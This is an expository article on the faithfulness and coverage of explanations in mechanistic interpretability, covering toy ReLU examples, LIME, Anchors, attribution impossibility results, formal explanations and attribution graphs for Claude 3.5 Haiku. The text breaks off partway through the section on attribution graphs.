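# Faithfulness and coverage of local and average-case explanations in mechanistic interpretability

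## What local, average and global explanations claim

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers inside it. Anyone with access to the network can inspect these numbers, but a list of them doesn't explain why a language model answered "Paris" or what it would do with an unfamiliar question. Researchers therefore look for shorter descriptions of the computation, and test them by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

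Most of the descriptions that researchers have found of neural networks' mechanisms hold for one input or on average over a set of inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask for more. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Because the definition also accepts other practical goals, an explanation that fails on arbitrary inputs might still be good enough for some purposes. To know which ones, a reader has to know exactly what the explanation claims.

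### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the residual stream twice. The attention heads add to it first. At each position, a head computes how much to take from each of the other positions it has access to, and adds a transformed mixture of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, this function was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(a) = max(0, a)).

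Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer is the token's starting representation plus everything these components have contributed so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this perspective central to the field because it lets a researcher ask what one component contributed. However, each contribution depends on all the earlier ones, and the simple sum leaves out the rescaling that the model applies to the stream before each component.

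A network's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. An explanation built from weights might therefore apply to every input, while one built from activations initially covers only the prompts used to record them.

In its last step, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often summarise a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a logit difference of 3 between "Paris" and "Rome" means the model gives "Paris" about twenty times the probability of "Rome", because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

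### Features, circuits and ablation

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they treat as each representing one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary that has many more directions than the vector has coordinates. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature. A transcoder uses the same sort of sparse dictionary to imitate a component, usually an MLP, by predicting its output from its input. It therefore describes a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point.

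A transcoder is a kind of surrogate, a simpler function that researchers fit to imitate all or part of a model and then study in its place. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which surrogates replace the parts they imitate.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The standard test of such a claim is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing how the behaviour changes. The experimenter can replace the contribution with zero, its mean over many inputs, or its value on another input, and these choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

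### Three questions that often run together

A local explanation is meant to hold for one input, or for inputs close to it. An average-case explanation is judged by its mean accuracy over a set of inputs, so it may be wrong on individual inputs. A global explanation is meant to reproduce the model's computation on every input in its domain.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Sharkey and colleagues contrast methods for explaining why a model made a particular decision with work that seeks "global" explanations of how it solves a general class of problems. Under those definitions, many of these global explanations are average-case. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish circuit research that looks for the components that recover a model's performance on a dataset of queries, such as number comparisons, from circuit research that traces how features combine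 to produce the output on a single query. A circuit could recover average performance on a dataset and still fail on many individual queries.

If an explanation is reported to be 90 per cent accurate, the figure could refer to the inputs on which it holds, the amount of computation it accounts for, or the size of its error. People often switch between these meanings.

Coverage of inputs is the share of inputs for which an explanation is claimed to hold. Coverage of computation is the share of the model's computation on a given input that the explanation accounts for. An explanation can have high coverage of one kind and low coverage of the other. For example, a finding that one attention head always attends to the preceding token could be true on every prompt and still account for almost none of the model's computation. A trace of a single prompt might account for most of the computation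 on that prompt without describing what the model does on any other.

An explanation with a small average error can still have a huge error in some cases. A worst-case guarantee bounds the error for every input, or every intervention, in a stated set. Averaging the error over sampled inputs cannot establish such a bound.

### A network with two pieces

All of this shows up in a network with one input and two hidden units:

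f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely.

When x is below 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = x. When x is above 1, both units are on and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1 and then falls.

At x = 0.5 the slope is +1, and the line y = x is a local explanation. (With many inputs and outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Here the table has a single entry.) The line is exact from 0 to 1, so it covers half the inputs. At x = 2 it predicts 2, but the true value is 0.

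The least-squares line over the whole range has slope zero, because the tent is symmetric about x = 1, and it sits at the mean of f, which is 1/2. The outputs of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the mean squared error is their variance, 1/12. The maximum error is 1/2, at both ends and at the peak. Taken as an account of the network, this line wrongly implies that x has no effect on the output. A small change in x moves the output by the same amount at every point except the fold, but the line misses this because the upward effect on one half cancels the downward effect on the other.

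Switching to worst-case error doesn't help, because the constant 1/2 is still the best line. A straight line's height at x = 1 is the average of its heights at 0 and 2, so every line differs from the tent by at least 1/2 at one or more of these points.

| Explanation | Inputs it claims | Mean squared error there | Largest error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope +1, kept to its own piece | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
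| Slope +1, extended | 0 to 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Constant 1/2 | 0 to 2 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Both pieces, with the fold at 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The global explanation must include both pieces and the rule for which one applies. It is guaranteed to hold only on its stated domain. For example, at x = −1 the network outputs 0, but the rule "below 1, output x" gives −1.

An average also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose 99% of inputs fall between 0 and 1, and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The extended line y = x now has a mean squared error of about 0.013, far below the constant's 1/12 on the original inputs, but it is still off by 2 at x = 2. Zhao (2026) raises a similar concern in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. Such pathways matter most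 when interpretability is used to rule out rare bad behaviour.

### Same outputs, different steps

Another description of the tent is 1 minus the distance from x to 1, or 1 − |x − 1|. This equals f at every point from 0 to 2, so it predicts the network's outputs exactly on that range. But it is wrong as an account of how this network computes them, because neither hidden unit computes a distance from 1. At x = 0.25, the distance is 0.75, while the two units hold 0.25 and 0.

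*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness that differ in this example. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness, which the paper calls explanatory faithfulness, means that the steps of the explanation match the steps of the model. The formal version compares the intermediate activations that the explanation gives at each layer with the model's own, over some distribution of data. Mechanistic faithfulness therefore also comes in degrees and depends on the choice of inputs, so an explanation can be both mechanistically faithful and local.

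Interventions can reveal differences between explanations that matching activations on ordinary data can miss. Switching off the second unit of the tent network raises the output at x = 2 from 0 to 2. The two-ReLU description predicts this change, but the distance description has no second unit to switch off. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include the choice of test in their definition. They measure each explained component's error against a tolerance, using either natural inputs or interventions as test data. They argue that only interventions establish that an explanation is causally faithful.

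*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a weaker standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This behavioural standard is sensible for a user who never looks inside the model. Its strictness depends on which inputs count as related. The slope at x = 0.5 passes easily if the related input is 0.6 and fails badly if it is 1.9.

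Coverage of computation also varies with the input here. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is active, so a description that names only that unit is complete. At x = 1.5 the first unit contributes 1.5 and the second contributes −1, so the same description omits one of the two active units. The claim that the second unit does nothing at x = 0.5 also depends on the ablation. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Setting it to its mean over all inputs, 1/4, lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, which makes the unit look important even though it is inactive on that input.

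### Why nobody can list the pieces of a large network

A function with two linear pieces is easy to write down, but the number of pieces can grow very fast as a network gains ReLU units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network computes a single linear function. A network with N hidden units therefore has at most 2^N linear regions, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

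Depth makes the growth exponential in practice as well as in theory, at least in networks built for the purpose. Doubling the height of the tent makes its outputs fill the range from 0 to 2 again, and feeding them into a second copy gives a graph with four pieces. Each further copy folds the previous result, which doubles the number of pieces. Zhao uses a rescaled version of this construction. Twenty copies need forty hidden units and give 1,048,576 pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a wider example, with four units in each layer and 4^L pieces after L layers.

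Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that at random initialisation the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line began very close to the number of neurons and stayed near it throughout training. They also show that the folded constructions are fragile. In their example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes most of the sawtooth, although Montúfar and colleagues had noted that a small enough change to the weights preserves every region.

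The total number of linear pieces can still be very large, because inputs vary along many directions at once. Hanin and Rolnick suggest, without a proof, that it is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of input dimensions. For 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, that is 10^30 pieces, which is far below the theoretical ceiling of 2^1000 (around 10^301) but still too many to list. The pieces also shrink as networks grow. In the digit networks, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, so a local slope is exact over a shorter range in a larger network.

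Transformers are not strictly piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations together and many recent models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. In a transformer, a "piece" can only mean a region where a single linear map approximates the model closely enough, and someone has to choose the error tolerance.

A global explanation can be shorter than a list of every piece. "Fold the interval in half twenty times" describes all 1,048,576 pieces of the stacked tent exactly, because every copy does the same thing. A short description exists whenever the pieces share enough structure, and researchers who search for mechanisms hope to find that structure. But small errors in such a description can grow. Each copy in the stacked tent doubles them, so an error of 0.001 after the first copy can reach about 1 after ten more, which is half the output range. Checking that each part is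 within a tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole is within the same tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues make a related criticism of how researchers divide networks into parts: if the parts are badly chosen, every local description can be correct and the descriptions together can still fail to explain the network.

It is an open question whether trained networks have enough human-understandable structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they do, at least where a network generalises beyond its training data, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if they don't.

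## LIME and Anchors, explaining one prediction from outside

One can build a local explanation without access to a network's weights or activations, by altering an input slightly, recording how the output changes, and summarising the pattern. LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018) both work this way, and they predate most of the work on the internals of language models. LIME made accuracy near one input an explicit goal, and Anchors added a statement of which other inputs the explanation covers. Because both methods treat the model as a black box, they can at best establish behavioural faithfulness.

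### Fitting a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple surrogate to a model's outputs near one input. The surrogate uses features a person can recognise, such as whether a word is present in a text or a patch is visible in an image, even if the model itself uses less readable features.

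To explain the output of a model f on an input x, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here L is the error of g in imitating f, π_x gives more weight to inputs closer to x, and Ω penalizes complexity. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues tested, g is a linear function of at most K words or patches, and L is a weighted sum of squared errors. The weight of an altered input z is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

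LIME makes altered versions of x by randomly removing words or greying out patches. It runs the model on each version and fits the surrogate to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to x.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a score of 0.9 out of 1 for being positive. With two words there are only four versions to query. If each removed word halves the weight, the fit looks like this:

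| Words kept | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| none | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

The surrogate starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and adds 0.2 if "bad" is present. It is off by 0.1 on the full phrase and by 0.4 on the empty text. With equal weights it would be off by 0.225 on all four inputs, so the weighting reduces the error on the phrase the user asked about and increases it on the empty text. But a linear surrogate can give "bad" only one weight, while in this model "bad" lowers the score on its own and raises it after "not". A user who reads only the weights would conclude that "bad" is a mildly positive word.

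Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. They also point out that the choice of recognisable parts can rule out the right explanation. For example, no set of visible patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Longer inputs have too many versions to query them all, so LIME samples them. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

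"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests it partly on classifiers whose features are known. These classifiers used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME succeeded here, but the fault affected nearly every prediction, so almost any explained photograph could reveal it. To find a rare fault this way, someone would first have to pick an input that triggers it.

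### Rules that state their own scope

Someone who has seen LIME's explanation for "not bad" might assume that "not" also makes "not good" more positive. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) criticize LIME, their own earlier method, for not telling users where its explanations stop applying. They propose replacing its explanations with if-then rules called anchors, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive".

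In Anchors, precision and coverage depend on a distribution D of altered versions of the input x. The precision of a rule is the probability that a sample from D gets the same prediction as x, given that the rule applies to the sample. Its coverage is the probability that it applies to a sample from D. A rule is an anchor if it applies to x and its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The algorithm returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

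Suppose a model rates "This movie is not bad" positive, and we run it on 1,000 altered versions of the sentence. If 400 of them contain "not" and the model rates 240 of those positive, the rule "contains 'not'" has coverage 0.40 and precision 0.60. If 100 contain both "not" and "bad" and the model rates 97 of those positive, the rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" has coverage 0.10 and precision 0.97. Only the longer rule is precise enough to be an anchor. Adding a condition can never raise coverage, because every text that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. It can raise or lower precision, and the search looks for conditions that raise it.

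Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give an example from a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one man's record, a loose rule applied to 7,438 test records and gave the right prediction for 95% of them. Adding conditions raised the rule's precision to 98% but reduced its coverage by more than three quarters, to 1,690 records.

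The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling from D until the estimate of each candidate's precision is reliable enough. The final rule meets the precision threshold with high probability, but this isn't a worst-case guarantee, because precision is an average over D and up to 5% of the samples the rule covers may get a different prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied explanations to new records from three datasets. Anchors gave precision between 93% and 99.7%, while LIME gave between 66% and 81% if the user applied it to every record. But the average anchor covered only between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test records. When they tuned a cut-off for LIME to match the anchors' precision, which a real user couldn't do, neither method consistently covered more.

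A study with 26 students found a similar trade-off. After one explanation on census data, students who saw anchors made predictions for 43.1% of the cases and got all of them right, while those who saw LIME explanations made predictions for 89.2% and got 68.3% of them right. On data about released prisoners, the two methods gave almost equal precision after one explanation. Much of the benefit of anchors seems to be that they show people when not to guess.

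Several local rules together can cover more of a model than one can. On the prisoner data, one anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, and ten chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. Coverage is harder to extend near the model's decision boundary, where almost any change to the input flips the prediction. For one census record that the model scored at 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

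### The same explanation on different inputs

Dasgupta and colleagues generalise precision to other kinds of explanation. They imagine a classifier that labels a landscape "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another image with the same explanation also gets the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the probability that another image containing a zebra gets that label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. For anchors, sufficiency equals precision.

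Precision and coverage are both probabilities over inputs drawn from some distribution, so they can change while the model and the explanation stay the same. Suppose the three failures of the "not bad" rule above were sentences like "not just bad but dreadful". On a website where half the texts with both words are like that, the rule's precision would fall to about 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the effect by splitting census records into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), while SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features using Shapley values from game theory, had the highest in the other (0.885).

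A perfect score may also mean very little. An explanation that highlights every word of a text has perfect consistency and sufficiency because it applies only to that text. Those scores are impossible to check, since no sample contains a second text with the same explanation. SHAP is perfectly consistent by construction, because its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have identical outputs. Yet its estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02, because hardly any two records had identical values. Coarser rounding raised the estimate to 0.95.

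The number of examples needed to verify an explanation method therefore grows with the number of different explanations it gives. In one test, Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain its own predictions. The true score was 1, but it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9.

### Choosing a neighbourhood

A local surrogate also depends on how far from the input the fit extends. The tent network described earlier rises from 0 to a peak at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. For the input x = 0.75, the best line has slope 1 when fitted over the range 0.5 to 1, and slope 0.48 when fitted over 0 to 1.5. Each slope is correct for its range, and neither is a better explanation in general.

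Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, plain gradients and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. The neighbourhood isn't always small. Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input, fits the model over that whole line.

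They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However accurate a surrogate is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. This is because every surrogate of that kind has an error of at least d somewhere, and one can draw the second neighbourhood around that point. For the tent and straight-line surrogates, d is 1/2, and the error of the line y = x exceeds it once x passes 1.25.

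The theorem implies that a claim to have found the best explanation is incomplete unless it specifies a neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't apply if the model is the same kind of function as the surrogate, because then d is zero and a local fit can recover the whole model. It also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood contains any input that matters in practice.

How much a local explanation shows about a model's behaviour elsewhere depends on what else is known about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because for any labels at other points, some polynomial fits them and has that gradient at the original point. The same gradient is informative if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

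### Attributions that add up to the output

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a number meant to express its contribution to the model's output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call a method complete if these numbers sum to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The paper's impossibility theorem does not cover LIME, because Bilodeau and colleagues class it with the local approximations, whose failures away from the input were already well understood.

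For the tent network with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at x = 1.5 to be f(1.5) − f(0) = 0.5. This attribution is positive, even though raising x at this point lowers the output. The straight line y = x/3 gets the same attribution at the same input, but raising x there raises the output. At x = 2 the tent's attribution is 0, although lowering x slightly would change the output.

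The general theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds to one feature within some distance of x, for example whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. They assume that the feature can vary continuously around x and that the baseline has some weight outside the range the user cares about. They also assume that the class of possible models can continue the same local behaviour in many piecewise linear ways, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. The model's behaviour far from x can then offset its behaviour near x and leave the attribution unchanged.

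This result describes the worst case over all models in the class, and training may rarely produce the troublesome ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods also fail on average, both for randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Researchers do rely on this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

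Despite the theorem, most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. The gradient answers the question for a very small change, and a user can test larger changes by running the model repeatedly with the feature altered. On the tent, the model outputs 0.6 at x = 1.4 and 0.4 at x = 1.6, so two queries show that the output is decreasing around x = 1.5. There seems to be little reason to use an attribution when someone can state their question this exactly.

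Correlated features can also make feature rankings unstable. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features that carry nearly the same information, so faithful rankings of their features will differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, concludes that no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable in this situation.

### Local explanations with a proof

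An abductive explanation is a set of the input's features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. It resembles an anchor whose precision is 1 under every distribution. It is local because it explains the prediction on one input, but its guarantee is worst-case and holds for every input that shares the chosen features. The set should contain no unnecessary features, since the full list of features always fixes the prediction.

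Suppose a model has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and outputs "yes" if a is true or if b and c are both true. When all three are true, {a} and {b, c} are both abductive explanations, because each set guarantees a "yes" and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it.

Checking such a guarantee case by case is soon impractical, because 30 free yes/no features have more than a billion combinations. The alternative is a neural network verifier, a program that determines whether any input in a stated set leads to a stated kind of output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explain in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers can do this exactly for ReLU networks, and then apply the same tools to a model's internal components. To find an abductive explanation, one can start with every feature fixed, free them one at a time, and fix a feature again if the verifier finds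 that the prediction could change. This takes one check per feature, although each check may be slow. The explanation it finds depends on the order in which features are freed. In the example, freeing a first leads to {b, c}, while freeing b first leads to {a}. Finding the shortest explanation may require comparing a great many sets.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses complexity theory to compare how hard local and global explanations are to compute. Small cases show that the answer depends on the model. A global counterpart of an abductive explanation is a set of features whose values determine the prediction on every input. If features can take any combination of values, the smallest such set contains every feature that can change the prediction on some input. This set is therefore unique, and one check per feature is enough to find it. In the example,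 it is {a, b, c}. So for a general model, the shortest local explanation can be harder to find than the shortest global one, although the global one is longer and may reveal little.

For a linear classifier the order is reversed, and the local question is easier than the global one. A single prediction can be explained by fixing features in order of how much they could do to overturn it, until the remaining ones can't overturn it even together. That takes little more computation than sorting a list. The global question is whether a feature with a small weight ever changes the result. It does so only if some combination of the other weights adds up to a value very close to the threshold, and no known method finds such combinations quickly in general.

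### Attribution in language models

Language models have many correlated inputs and are far from linear, so the theory gives reason to expect problems. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested two common kinds of attribution on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One ranks tokens by the attention they receive, and the other by the gradient of the output. The four English tasks were sentiment in short texts, sentiment in long film reviews, logical inference between sentences, and news topics.

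For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that the attribution ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so chance would give 50%. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two scores. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

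Seven models, four tasks and two attribution methods make 56 configurations. In 18 of them the win rate was below 50%, meaning the highlighted tokens usually preserved the prediction less well than random tokens. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients. In some sentences the gradient method ranked the word "a" highest and ignored the adjectives.

The figure of 18 probably overstates how often attribution is worse than chance. Nine of the win rates are within five points of 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other middling configurations extend about five points either way. But a method that only ties with random tokens is not a useful explanation either. The results also vary widely by task. Gradients scored 97.2% for one model on logical inference, and attention scored 94.9% for another on long reviews.

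The measured faithfulness also depends on how the experimenter removes the other tokens. Deletion leaves broken sentences that the model rarely saw in training, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing those tokens with tokens from other texts. This switch lowered attention's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6% for one model on logical inference. Five of the 28 attention configurations crossed the 55% mark, which they treat as positive evidence. Rephrasing the prompt's instruction for one sentiment task also lowered GPT-2's attention score from 72.7% to 43.4%.

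The study tested LIME only on BERT, an older and smaller language model. On short sentiment texts, LIME preserved the prediction better than the three alternatives, but the words it chose were significantly better than random ones for just 11.4% of the texts. On long reviews, LIME's words were never significantly better than random ones, while words chosen using gradients were significantly better for 57.4% of the reviews.

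Someone judging the highlighted words by eye would not see any of this. For three of the language models, Basu and Chakraborty compared the attributions on the inference task with the words people had marked as important, and found no detectable correlation between agreement with people and the win rate.

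## Attribution graphs, tracing one prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Like LIME and Anchors, an attribution graph explains a single prediction. LIME and Anchors do this from outside the model, while an attribution graph's nodes are features inside it, and its edges are supposed to show how those features lead from the prompt to the answer. Anthropic researchers introduced the current form of the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

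Each graph covers one prompt, so its value depends on how much of the model's computation on that prompt it accounts for and whether the model takes the steps in the graph.

### A transcoder that writes to many layers

The method starts with a surrogate for the model's MLPs. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

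a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, a^ℓ lists the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of the true MLP output y^ℓ. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector in W_enc, which determines what it responds to, and decoder vectors in the matrices W_dec, which determine what it writes to each layer.

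Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i),

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The first term is the error in imitating the MLPs. The second penalises active features, and because tanh levels off, a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if its activation rises further. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

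The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The case studies on Haiku therefore use the less accurate surrogate.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature for it in each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph replaces with features in layer 1.

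### Exact on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a full replacement model. Its most likely next token matched that of the 18-layer model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues only used prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure. The two models disagree partly because errors compound. Each layer's features receive inputs that earlier layers have distorted, and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, which stayed close to their original accuracy when transcoders replaced only the late layers but became less accurate when transcoders replaced every layer.

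Agreement between a model and its replacement depends heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the study's prompts. Neither figure is a general accuracy rate for replacement models.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream, and freeze both at those values in the replacement. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for the given input, because the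 error terms are specific to it.

The error terms guarantee the match however bad the surrogate is. For example, the tent network from the first section outputs 0.5 at x = 1.5. If we approximate it with the line y = x, which gives 1.5, the error term is −1. The corrected surrogate, x − 1, matches the network at x = 1.5, but at x = 1.6 it gives 0.6 and the network gives 0.4. The surrogate implies that raising x from 1.5 raises the network's output, but the output falls.

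Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. This comparison seems a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, and nothing in the construction ensures that the local replacement model does.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians (local slopes) of per-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, most of the agreement came from features that closely copy one of the MLP's own neurons. In late layers, an MLP reduced to its most active neurons matched the full MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. It's unclear how far these results apply to cross-layer transcoders.

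### Drawing and pruning the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is a linear weight. The weight adds up every route by which the source's decoder vectors can reach the target's encoder vector, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads:

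w(s→t) = Σ d_s^ℓ · J^ℓ · e_t.

The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before that of t. The vector d_s^ℓ is what s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The Jacobian J^ℓ describes how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ would reach t if the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators all stayed fixed.

With these parts fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and −0.2 from an error node, for a total input of 3. If the Texas feature were half as active and nothing else changed, the input would be 2.

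Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. They represent influence that the transcoder does not account for.

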